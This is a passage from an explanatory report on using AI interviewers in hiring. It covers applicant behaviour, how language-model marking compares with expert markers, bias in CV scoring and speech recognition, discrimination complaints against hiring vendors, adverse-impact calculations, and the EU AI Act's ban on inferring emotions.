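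A one-way interview could do more damage because many more people give up. If 40% of all applicants completed it, as in the technology-job experiment, but only 30% of the exceptional ones did, 200 people would remain, of whom 30 would be exceptional. The exceptional share would fall to 15%, and the hospital would lose 70 of its 100 exceptional applicants before anyone assessed them.

### What would help applicants show their emotional skill?

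Even where the law allows it, not telling applicants that AI will assess them may not stop them from adapting their behaviour to it. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a game-based hiring test without being told whether a human or an algorithm would assess them. Most suspected an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly reported adapting their behaviour slightly more. Many employers already don't make their use of AI clear, since 70% of the US job seekers in Greenhouse's survey who had faced AI evaluation said nobody had clearly told them about it beforehand.

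There is better evidence for explaining the assessment to applicants. In both of Lakhiwal and colleagues' interview experiments, an explanation reduced invented answers and stress to about the level seen when applicants expected a person to evaluate them. The University of Georgia reports that applicants learned that the software would examine facial expressions, keywords and the sentiment of their words, and would rate qualities including teamwork and personality. A similar explanation made no clear difference to people who expected a human evaluator, which suggests that uncertainty about AI caused the additional invention and stress.

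But an explanation can also tell applicants what to claim. In the experiment by Goergen and colleagues, people who read that an algorithm might be able to process emotions emphasized their emotional qualities more than they did for a human assessor. If a hospital announces that its software scores compassion, applicants will probably emphasize how compassionate they are. This matters less if applicants have to use the skill, for example by calming an angry relative. If they all know that this is the task, they will all try to do it, and the differences between them should depend more on ability than on who guessed the criteria.

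Interviewers often ask about concrete situations because a specific story is harder to invent than a general claim. In the writing-job experiment, Lakhiwal and colleagues asked applicants to describe a time they had solved a problem creatively and to explain how they would handle an error in published work. Applicants still invented more for an unexplained AI than for a person. The researchers didn't compare these questions with vaguer ones, so concrete questions may reduce invention without preventing it.

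If the software played the angry relative, the design of the simulation would matter. Goergen and colleagues cite work by Suen and Hung in which AI interfaces could increase or decrease faking, depending partly on how much social presence they had.

Promising human review makes applicants more willing to take part and brings how they present themselves somewhat closer to how they would to a person. In Greenhouse's later survey, 49% of job seekers said that human review of their answers would make them more willing to take an AI interview, while 40% said the same of an explanation of the evaluation. Zhao and Wei cite research in which people reacted better to an organisation when a manager reviewed the AI's decision to reject them. In the ranking experiment, promising that a person would make the final decision roughly halved the shift towards analytical qualities.

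The review also has to be independent of the software's score. When Lakhiwal and colleagues showed evaluators the AI's scores, the evaluators relied on them and discounted their own judgement, even though the scores did not distinguish honest from dishonest applicants. An employer could hide the score until the reviewer has watched the interview and recorded a judgement, but this would use up some of the time the software saves. In the customer-service experiment, recruiters already took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as from human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

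## Is knowledge-based assessment safe to automate?

People who want a human interviewer to judge empathy usually assume, with good reason, that software can test knowledge. A knowledge question can have a fixed marking scheme, so anyone who doubts a mark can check it. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) gives the example of a maths question that asks for the highest common factor of 84 and 126. The scheme awards one mark for a correct method, such as breaking either number into its prime factors, and one for the answer, 42. If the software gave no marks for 42, anyone checking against the scheme would see the mistake.

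Software can also mark consistently. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues had three language models each mark the same 165 pieces of student work five times. Depending on the model, 87% to 99% of the pieces received the same degree class every time. But consistent marks can still be wrong, so an employer also needs to know how they compare with an expert's.

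### How closely do language models agree with expert markers?

Fox and colleagues tested models on 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the national exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two examiners had independently marked each answer. Each model received the question, the marking scheme and the answer, with a one-line instruction to mark it. The table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means identical marks. Large disagreements lower the figure more than small ones.

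| Subject | Best model with the examiners | The two examiners with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Science | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| English | 0.75 | 0.65 |

A model that makes fewer mistakes than two examiners will agree with each of them more closely than they agree with each other, because the examiners make different mistakes.

The comparison slightly favours the software, because the researchers picked the best model for each subject after seeing the results. They also work for Medly AI, the company that set the mock exams. Still, most of the models they tried marked maths and science about as consistently as a second examiner. The software's lead was largest in English, where marking is most subjective, although that result came from only eight questions. In maths, the examiners hardly disagreed. The questions with the clearest answers may therefore be the safest to mark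 automatically, but they leave the least room to improve on human marking.

Longer work is harder to mark. Corsi and colleagues compared the three models' marks with the official ones for 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The highest correlation between a model's marks and the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. In an earlier study of compulsory psychology courses, the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The software therefore matched the official marks at Cambridge about as well as some pairs of human markers in that study matched each other, and did slightly worse than any of those pairs at the other two universities.

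All three models also gave marks closer to the middle of the scale than human markers did. On average, they marked first-class work about 12 points out of 100 lower, and work that human markers had placed below 50 about 12 points higher. An employer with a pass mark of 70 would therefore reject many people whose work a human marker had scored above 70.

Results for technical subjects are better. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), human markers agreed with each other at 0.949, and every model fell short of that. The models came closest on the first of the exam's four levels of cognitive complexity. A structured marking guide improved agreement for all of them, whereas in the university study a full guide helped none of the models and made one less accurate. Employers therefore can't assume a method that worked for one test will work for another.

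A mark that is easy to check may be less accurate. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), GPT-5's marks agreed with a human marker's at 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 did better when the researchers simply asked for a mark than when they took it through the marking in stages, which would have made it easier to see how it reached a mark.

A second model isn't much of a safeguard either. In Corsi and colleagues' study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) found something similar in programming courses, where models agreed with each other more than with teachers. Some of that gap may reflect knowledge the teachers had about their students that the models lacked.

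For technical interviews, the best evidence is still that the outside developer agreed with the AI interviewer 96% of the time about whether applicants had shown any skill. Aka and colleagues also report that 7.5% of the applicants who completed the interview listed all three required technologies on their CVs but could not show knowledge of any of them.

### How much does the result depend on the set-up?

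*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) reports an audit of four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It tested whether a model responds sensibly when an applicant has or lacks the qualifications a job requires. The audit used CVs, not interviews, but this task ought to be easier than marking a spoken answer.

The researchers used another language model to write a basic CV for each of 14 jobs, including jobs in medicine, education and software. They removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, which gave them 210 CVs. Because they had made the changes, they knew which version should score higher. Each of the four models judged every CV 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

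When the researchers removed required qualifications and asked the models to check for them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro noticed they were missing 87% of the time and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. All four models also picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer can avoid this order effect by having the software score each applicant separately.

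Separate scores also have problems. MiniMax-M3's average score for one software engineer fell from 72 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed from the CV, but the model recommended both versions for the shortlist every time. The score that best separated a model's recommendations from its rejections also varied, from 53 out of 100 for one model to 73 for two others. An employer that switched models but kept a pass mark of 65 could change which candidates passed, even if the job stayed the same.

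The CVs were artificial, and the best closed models are more capable than these four. The audit also didn't test whether high scorers would do the job well. Still, it gives employers a reason to test the exact combination of model, instructions and pass mark they intend to use, and to retest when any of these changes.

### Does a spoken test measure knowledge or fluency?

Sun Peng, the recruiter who gave up an AI interview tool, worried that it marked down capable technicians who expressed themselves poorly. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested a version of this problem. They prepared a confident answer and a hedged answer with the same content for each of 100 interview questions. For example, one applicant might say that an index speeds up a database search, and another might say, "I think an index might speed it up."

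Seven language models scored the answers on a five-point scale. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, about a fifth lower. (The paper's headline figure of 25.6% appears to express the gap as a share of the lower score.) Hedging also affected judgements of technical knowledge. One model, Llama 70B, rated the applicant as having at least a basic technical understanding in 7 of 11 confident interviews but only 2 of 11 hedged ones.

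In real interviews, people often hedge because they are unsure, so a marker who takes hedging into account will sometimes be right. Human interviewers may do this too, but the experiment did not include any for comparison. The models tested were also smaller than the best ones available at the time. Even so, if a test is meant to measure knowledge, two answers with the same content should get the same mark.

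Other differences in language can also affect scores. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which two language models scored interview transcripts from India and the UK differently. The gap remained after the researchers swapped details such as gender, caste and region, and they attributed it to how people used language.

Written tests don't remove the problem entirely. In Corsi and colleagues' study, measurable features of the writing, together with the student's university, accounted for 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11% of the variation in human marks. Measures of sentence complexity and readability were linked to the models' marks but had no detectable link to human marks.

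How much this matters depends on the job. A receptionist has to speak clearly, so a test that rewards clear speech measures something relevant. A laboratory technician may rarely need to explain anything to a stranger, so the employer could instead set a practical task, or short written questions marked against a list of the facts a good answer must contain. Either would also avoid speech-recognition errors, which affect people with some accents and disabilities more than others.

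### Does a correct answer still show what the applicant knows?

If AI supplied an applicant's answers, the score doesn't show an employer what the applicant knows, even if the marking is perfect. Applicants now have easy access to software that answers most knowledge questions well, and in a remote test there may be nobody to stop them using it.

A dispute at Brown University in 2026 shows how little an unsupervised test can reveal. Roberto Serrano, an economics professor, set a take-home exam that barred books and outside help. The average was 96 out of 100, compared with 65 to 80 on his earlier exams, which he considered easier. He then announced that the final exam would be supervised and in person. Of the 86 students, 27 dropped the course or skipped the final. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, analysed the scores of the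 other 59, whose average fell from 95.7 to 48.8.

The fall in scores proves little by itself, since the final may have been harder or students may have been nervous. But if both exams had measured the same ability, students who did better on the first should generally have done better on the second. Topaz and Bahl calculated that the correlation should have been about 0.4 to 0.7 under the innocent explanations they modelled, but it was 0.06. They stress that the scores can't prove AI use or identify who was responsible, because a final that tested very different knowledge could have produced the same pattern.

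Either way, the take-home score barely predicted how a student would do under supervision. Older unsupervised tests predicted this much better. Topaz and Bahl cite a meta-analysis in which people's supervised and unsupervised scores correlated at 0.58, and a study from before modern AI assistants that found a correlation of 0.59 among about 2,000 students.

Cheating with AI could reduce the share of passing applicants who know the material. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 200 of them know the material. If everyone is honest, 90% of those who know it pass the test, as do 10% of those who don't. Then 260 people pass, and 69% of them know the material. Now suppose 40% of the people who don't know it cheat with AI, and all of them pass. Then 548 people pass, and only 33% of them know the material.

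Only 20 of the 452 people who fail know the material, so the employer can still use the test to rule people out. But a pass is much weaker evidence than it was. If the employer takes only the highest scorers, honest applicants who make ordinary mistakes will lose out to dishonest ones who make none.

### How common is this, and what are employers doing about it?

Almost all new graduates have used AI for assessments. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites UK surveys in which the share of students who had used it for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025 and 94% in 2026. Universities permit much of this use, so these figures don't measure cheating.

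In recruitment, Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) reports a survey by the Institute of Student Employers (ISE) in which 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct, including unauthorised AI use. ISE's own summary (2026) says that AI misconduct and record numbers of applications are disrupting graduate recruitment. The 92% figure doesn't measure how many applicants cheated, and nobody has a good estimate of how many get AI help during interviews, because those who do have reason to hide it.

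Employers also disagree about whether they can detect candidates' use of AI. A Robert Half survey cited by Wilson found that 79% of hiring managers believed they could spot AI in written applications. But *Four Years of GenAI* (2026) found that only 27% of hiring professionals were very or extremely confident they could tell AI-assisted work from genuine skill during interviews. Neither survey tested how well respondents could actually do this.

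Suspicion of AI harms honest applicants. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports that 90% of recruiters in one study admitted turning away real candidates they had mistaken for AI. A Manchester recruiter told Tech Times UK that delays, filler phrases and unnatural language can give away someone using AI in an interview. Applicants who are nervous or speaking a second language may show all of these signs without using AI.

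Some employers have changed their methods. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that more than half of the employers in Greenhouse's survey of recruiters and hiring managers had added an extra human interview. *Four Years of GenAI* found a shift towards tasks that interviewers can watch and that AI does little to help with. But *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) cites a survey of 32 people who recruit software engineers, and most of their organisations had not adapted their assessments to AI coding tools.

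Universities offer the clearest example of a retreat from unsupervised tests. Topaz and Bahl report that Princeton scheduled 168 take-home final exams in spring 2025 and 49 a year later.

Employers can also allow AI and test what applicants do with it. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* suggests asking applicants to break a problem down, check and debug the AI's code, then explain and change the result. This suits jobs in which people will use AI anyway, but it is less suitable for hiring a nurse who must notice a dangerous dose at a patient's bedside.

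### Would a live conversation tell an employer more?

Katie Dolgin, a Toronto recruiter whom Wilson interviewed, thinks polished applications have made conversation the better source of evidence. If a CV mentions a technical improvement, she likes to ask, "What did you try first that didn't work?" Someone who did the work should be able to answer that and the follow-up questions.

If she is right, limiting AI interviewers to testing knowledge has a weakness in the part most people consider safe. Employers would use software to ask the knowledge questions, which applicants can most easily get other software to answer, and have people assess emotional skill. An applicant who has to calm an angry actor in the same room would find it much harder to get help.

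But a live AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions too, and a human interviewer on a video call can't see everything on the applicant's desk. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* accepts that a correct remote answer may no longer show who did the reasoning, but rejects the conclusion that remote interviews are useless. The experiments by Aka and colleagues support that view, because the AI interview caught many applicants exaggerating, and those applicants can't have had much effective help. AI assistance has improved since then, however, so the same interview may work less well now.

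None of these studies compares human and AI interviewers when some applicants have secret help, so it is unclear whether a human would protect an employer any better. Supervision probably matters more than who asks the questions. An employer could use a remote test to rule out people who clearly lack the knowledge, then give the rest a short test in person, with software marking both.

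## Is it fair to give some applicants a person and others a machine?

Under the jobs version of the claim, applicants for nursing posts would talk to a person and applicants for programming posts to software. Two people with the same stammer or foreign accent would get different treatment because they wanted different jobs.

One argument for this boundary is that applicants for care and service jobs would be interviewed by someone who can respond to them. A good interviewer notices when an applicant has misheard a question and repeats it, and waits if the applicant stammers. A one-way interview with a countdown does neither, and Zheng Junping's interview moved on while he was still introducing himself. A live AI interviewer can repeat a question, but if it mishears an answer, the applicant may never find out.

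### Whose speech does software mishear?

Most scoring models read a transcript, so a transcription error can spoil an answer before the software has judged it. Researchers measure these errors with the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken

If an applicant says "I didn't raise my voice" and the software transcribes it as "I did raise my voice", one error in five words, or 20%, reverses the meaning of an answer about staying calm. The error rate can exceed 100% because added words also count as errors.

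*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, cites a study in which commercial systems' error rate was nearly twice as high for speakers of African American Vernacular English as for white speakers. Error rates also tend to be higher for older adults and for people with regional or non-native accents, whose voices are often scarce in the recordings developers use for training.

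Speech recognition works much worse for some second-language speakers. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) compared 26 accent groups. OpenAI's Whisper models had error rates of 58–96% before the researchers adapted them, with gaps of 92 to 124 percentage points between the best- and worst-recognised accents. The recordings were probably unusually hard to transcribe. Meta's Seamless models had smaller gaps, of 42 to 53 points, and further training cut one model's gap to 28.5 points.

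Some studies have found that speech recognition software makes more errors for women, but *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports far more for men in one widely used set of recordings, before any adjustment for differences such as recording quality. An employer therefore can't rely on a vendor's general figures and would need to test the software on people like its own applicants.

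Deaf speakers face the most severe problem. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped a deaf woman bring a case against the software company Intuit and its interview supplier, HireVue. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which several speech-recognition systems performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, getting half the words wrong on average. It also cites research showing that popular systems do significantly worse for people with speech disabilities. Newer systems may well do better, but even a perfect scoring model can't judge an answer if half the words are transcribed wrongly.

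Developers have no simple way to remove these gaps. *ACES* (2026), which tested an older speech model on seven accents, found that removing accent information from the model could widen the gap.

Asking a person to watch the recording helps only if they listen to the applicant rather than rely on the subtitles. In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), viewers gave speakers lower ratings when the automatic subtitles contained errors. Hiring managers often watch recorded interviews with such subtitles, and earlier research found that interview systems made more transcription errors for people with non-standard accents. A manager could mark an applicant down because of these errors while believing the judgement was entirely their own.

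All of this supports giving a human interviewer to anyone whose speech the software gets wrong, whatever job they want. Software is as likely to mishear a deaf programmer as a deaf nurse, but a rule that reserved human interviewers for jobs that need emotional skill would help only the nurse.

### What happened at Intuit?

The woman in the ACLU case, called D.K. in the complaint, is Pawnee and speaks with a deaf accent. She began seasonal work for Intuit in late 2019, answering customers' questions about its tax software. According to the complaint, customers rated her well, but she scored poorly on one measure because the software checking whether staff followed their scripts did not recognise all her words. Intuit then moved her from phone calls to text chat. It later promoted her to a role supporting a team of about 400 tax associates, and she earned a bonus every year.

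In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit invited her to a one-way interview on HireVue's platform. She asked for a human captioner to help her follow the spoken questions. The complaint alleges that Intuit told her to turn on the platform's own subtitles, that there was no option to do so, and that she had to use the less accurate automatic captions in her web browser.

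Most of the dozen or so video questions were about managing people, such as how she would resolve a conflict or deal with an employee who arrived late. Only a few tested her knowledge of tax law. Intuit rejected her, and she later received an email advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening". In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she called that comment "deeply offensive" to her as a deaf woman. The assessment also contradicted her supervisors, who had praised her communication, a skill that a human interviewer is supposed to judge better than a machine.

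Both companies reject the complaint. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that it was "entirely without merit" and wrongly assumed that Intuit had used HireVue's AI-based assessment. Intuit said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. The complaint went to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. In November 2025 Public Justice, one of the organisations representing her, listed no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and no later ruling appears to be public.

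If Friedman is right, we can learn little from the case about machine scoring. But the allegation about captions would remain, because a recorded question is just as hard for a deaf applicant to follow when a person scores the answer. The advice about listening would also have come from a person or a standard template. In that case, a human evaluator did not protect her, but a live conversation with proper captions might have.

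### Would a human interviewer be fairer to autistic applicants?

Tests of emotional skill can disadvantage autistic people even without an interview. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria, a company that sells hiring tests. In one of its tests, Emotify, applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU says Emotify closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people.

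The ACLU (2024) had already brought a complaint about the consulting company Aon and filed discrimination charges on behalf of an autistic applicant who took Aon's tests. Legal Dive reports that one of these, a personality test, includes a question about whether applicants have difficulty telling how someone feels from their face. An honest autistic applicant may well say yes and lose marks. The ACLU also says in its complaint that Aon's video-interview software looks for remarks that match the qualities in the personality test, which would penalise the same applicant twice.

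These are an advocacy group's allegations, and an employer could reply that nurses need to notice how patients feel. But reading faces is only one way to do that, and facial expressions are unreliable evidence of emotion. A nurse who finds faces hard to read may ask patients how they are and act on their answers. A test of reading faces in photographs would measure her difficulty but not how well she works around it.

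A human interviewer might not treat her any better. Colin Killick, who runs the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, said in the ACLU's announcement that well-qualified autistic people routinely lose jobs for avoiding eye contact or small talk. Software that scores only a transcript has no data on where an applicant is looking. Requiring human interviews for care jobs could therefore make an autistic applicant's manner matter more, especially if the interview is unstructured and the interviewer is looking for warmth.

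### Are human interviewers biased too?

In many countries women hold most of the jobs in nursing, teaching and care, and care homes and hotels rely heavily on migrants. If human interviewers are biased against women or migrants, keeping software out of hiring for these jobs would preserve that bias where many of them apply.

There is some evidence of human bias, though it doesn't come from care work. In the technology-job experiment by Avery and colleagues, men made up a slightly larger share of the recruiters' top quarter than of all applicants. In the customer-service experiment, a larger share of respondents reported gender discrimination after a human interview than after an AI one, though very few did in either group. Gloor and colleagues describe a preference for humorous men, which an interviewer could mistake for a judgement of social skill.

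The recruiters in the technology experiment also tended to give an applicant similar marks for every answer, even though they had fixed questions and a scoring scale, which should limit this. An interviewer who dislikes an applicant's accent or lack of eye contact in the first minute could give lower marks for everything that follows.

Not every test finds bias. *Lost in Transcription* showed viewers the same videos with different accents and did not detect an effect on their ratings, possibly because of how the researchers varied the accents. Bias can also favour different groups in different jobs. An interviewer who thinks of caring as women's work may prefer women as nurses and doubt a man who applies to work in a nursery, but also doubt a woman who applies to be an engineer.

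Software that has learned recruiters' prejudices from their ratings would not help, and any software can spread a mistake further than one recruiter can. A prejudiced recruiter harms the applicants she meets, but they may find a fairer one at the next company. If many employers buy the same software and it can't recognize words spoken in someone's accent, that person may fail at all of them. But an employer can run thousands of recorded answers through the software before using it and check whether changing only the speaker's accent changes the score. The employer can't test a recruiter this way, because a recruiter gets tired and remembers the previous answer.

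People seem willing to judge software by how it compares with human recruiters. *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters* (Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,382 participants. Participants trusted an algorithm more, and were more willing to use it, if they learned that it led to more women or members of racial minorities being hired than human recruiters did, and trusted it less if they learned that it led to fewer. The experiments measured trust, not actual hiring, but they suggest that many people who object to AI interviewers would change their minds if the results were fairer.

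### How can an employer check for adverse impact?

Adverse impact is a markedly lower pass rate for one protected group than for another. Suppose 200 women and 200 men take an interview, and 60 of the women and 80 of the men pass. The pass rates are 30% and 40%, and the employer divides the lower rate by the higher one:

impact ratio = 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. This interview's ratio is just below that, and would have been exactly 0.8 if four more women had passed.

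The guideline's official status is changing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the commission voted to do so on 8 December 2026, but employers remain liable for disparate impact under federal law. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) covers a vote that day to stop collecting data on the race and sex of large companies' workers, but does not mention the four-fifths rule. Employers can still calculate the ratio for both human interviewers and software.

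A low ratio may be due to chance. If women and men were equally likely to pass, a gap as large as the one in the example would occur less than one time in 20. If there were only 20 women and 20 men, and six women and eight men passed, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

The ratio also can't show whether the interview chose the right people. If an interview chose applicants at random, the ratio would usually be close to 1 in a large pool, but the interview would be worthless. A good test can produce a low ratio if one group of applicants has less of the experience the job needs. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under civil-rights law for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Answering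 that takes evidence about performance, which pass rates don't provide.

If all the applicants in the technology-job experiment who weren't men were women, women reached the recruiters' top quarter at about 0.85 times the rate of men, which satisfies the guideline. Men reached the software's top quarter at only about 0.64 times the rate of women, which is too low to satisfy it. Yet the software's scores predicted applicants' later careers at least as well as the recruiters' scores did. The employer should investigate the difference in selection rates, but it can't determine from the ratios which shortlist was fairer.

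An employer that calculates pass rates only from completed interviews will miss some of the damage. In the same experiment, women were less likely than men to complete a one-way interview, and those pass rates would leave out the women who gave up, even if the format deterred them.

The people whom speech recognition serves worst may be too few for their pass rate to show a problem. If two of the 400 applicants in the example were deaf and the software failed them both, their pass rate would be zero, but two failures could easily be due to chance. Grouping all second-language speakers together would give a larger sample but hide the accents with the highest error rates. To protect these applicants, an employer has to test the software on recordings of similar speech before using it, or compare its transcripts with what the applicants said.

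### Is an applicant owed a human hearing?

Some objections would remain even if pass rates were equal and every score were accurate. Pang Shi objected that the applicant and the employer cannot sense each other as two people do. Applicants have to give an account of themselves, often when their income depends on it. Software can produce reasons for rejecting them, but it cannot feel ashamed if the decision was bad. Arguably they deserve a listener who can, and who understands what is at stake for them, might reconsider, and is someone they can hold responsible for the decision.

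But people accept many impersonal assessments. Students sit written exams without feeling insulted, and employers have always rejected most applicants on their CVs without hearing from them. A recruiter who makes up his mind after one answer doesn't give applicants much of a hearing either. In the customer-service experiment, most applicants who had a choice preferred the AI interviewer, knowing that a person would make the decision. Their choice suggests that employers owe people a human who takes responsibility for the result more than a human interviewer.

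If applicants have a right to be heard, it is hard to see why that right should depend on the job. A programmer needs an income as much as a nurse does and finds an unexplained rejection no easier to bear. An argument from dignity therefore supports human involvement for all applicants, not only those applying for jobs that need emotional skill.

The questions may matter more than the job. A nurse might have to describe a patient's death, and telling that story to a camera, when perhaps nobody will ever watch the recording, is very different from giving the trade name of a concrete additive. But applicants for the technology jobs also had to talk about a time when they felt overwhelmed. If nurses should have a human listener for personal questions, so should programmers.

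Reciprocity is a further reason for a hospital or school to provide a human interviewer. It expects its staff to give patients or pupils their full attention, so it sets a poor example if it gives applicants none. Applicants are also choosing an employer. A nurse who talks with a ward manager learns something about how the ward treats people, which she can't learn from a recording. But that conversation could happen in a later round, as long as it takes place before she accepts the job.

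The number of applicants limits what anyone can reasonably demand. Interviewing 1,000 people for 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one recruiter. If the employer can spare only 100 hours and only people may interview, the recruiter could interview 300 applicants and would have to judge the other 700 on their CVs alone. With software, all 1,000 could answer questions and the recruiter could still talk to 300 of them. Some of the 700 would surely prefer a machine interview to none, particularly those whose CVs undersell them.

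### Will well-paid applicants get the people?

Employers tend to choose between human and AI interviewers based on a job's seniority and number of applicants rather than the emotional skill it requires. They use AI interviewers most in front-line and early-career hiring. Senior jobs attract fewer applicants, and hiring mistakes cost more, so employers have good reason to have managers interview for them. If this pattern continues, most applicants for well-paid jobs will have a human interviewer, while many others will be interviewed by AI.

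A boundary based on emotional skill would partly counteract this. Care assistants, who usually earn little, would get a human interviewer, and well-paid programmers would get the software. But warehouse workers would still get the software. The employer would also decide which jobs need emotional skill, and could easily say that a director's job depends on leadership and empathy while a call-centre job is standardised, even though O*NET rates service orientation almost as highly for customer-service representatives as for nurses.

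Applicants in the customer-service experiment were slightly more likely to get a job offer after an AI interview than after a human one, so meeting a machine isn't always a disadvantage. The greater unfairness may be how much time software lets employers demand from applicants. Someone who applies for 50 low-paid jobs and has a half-hour AI interview for each gives up 25 hours, mostly for employers that will reject them. An employer that has to pay a recruiter for every interview has a reason to invite only people with a real chance of being hired, and software largely removes that reason.

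## What does the law let an AI interviewer infer and decide?

The main laws on AI in hiring do not distinguish between testing knowledge and judging emotional skill. Some restrict the data that software may use to judge an applicant, such as the face or voice. Others depend on whether the software makes the decision itself, influences the person who does, or produces a much lower pass rate for one protected group. An employer could therefore use software to score compassion legally, or break the law by using it to test knowledge, such as drug doses.

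The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others that it classifies as high-risk.

### When does the EU ban software from inferring emotions?

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans selling or using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

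The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out how the Commission reads each part of the ban. On that reading, an AI interviewer is unlawful if all of the following are true:

1. A company sells it or puts it into service for this purpose, or an employer uses it. Both the vendor and its customer can therefore break the rule.
2. It identifies or infers an emotion, such as anger, embarrassment or satisfaction.
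3. It does so from biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or physical behaviour, such as facial expressions, tone of voice, posture or typing rhythm.
4. It does so in a workplace or an educational institution.
5. Neither the medical nor the safety exception applies.

The Commission's guidelines apply the workplace ban on emotion recognition to recruitment and probationary periods. The Commission includes job applicants, who do not yet work for the employer, because employers already have more power than applicants during recruitment and emotion recognition is just as intrusive at that stage. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could read the ban more narrowly.

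The second condition separates an expression from the feeling behind it. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that interview software may observe that a candidate is smiling but may not conclude that the candidate is happy. The distinction matches the findings of a review by Barrett and colleagues, which the Commission's guidelines cite among their reasons for doubting emotion recognition.

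Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out that a company could describe its product as detecting only smiles when it infers what workers feel. If an AI interviewer counted smiles towards a friendliness score, the vendor could argue that friendliness is a habit and not an emotion. But the Commission says that companies cannot escape the ban by renaming emotions as attitudes, and gives an "angry attitude" as an example. A friendliness score that relied on the applicant seeming cheerful would be risky for the same reason.

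### Does the ban cover an interview transcript?

The Commission reads the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data. The ban's wording doesn't mention this condition, which the Commission takes from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. It concludes that software may infer emotions from written text. An AI interviewer could therefore infer from a transcript that an applicant felt guilty about a patient's death, and record this, without breaking the ban, but the ban would apply if it inferred the same guilt from a trembling voice.

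A model that processes the interview recording rather than a transcript also receives the applicant's pitch, pauses and volume. If it marks the applicant as nervous, the employer may struggle to show that the judgement came from the words alone. A typed interview can carry a similar risk, because the Commission counts typing rhythm as biometric data.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies a possible gap in the ban. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, defines biometric data as only data that can confirm someone's identity. The AI Act's definition is broader, and the Commission uses it, although under one of the Act's recitals the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court chose the narrower definition, the ban might not cover software that infers moods from voices but cannot identify the speakers.

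It is also unclear whether the ban covers intentions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes them, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. This could matter to a call centre that wants to know whether an applicant will soon leave. Wolters Kluwer and the Dutch data-protection authority read the ban as covering software that infers such intentions from biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the wording leaves intentions out.

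Stress is also difficult to classify, because the Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from its definition of emotion but does not specify whether stress is one of them. The Commission says that employers generally may not monitor stress levels at work, which suggests that it regards stress as an emotion. Technology's Legal Edge concludes that the ban covers a video-interview product that infers enthusiasm, confidence, stress or disengagement from faces and voices.

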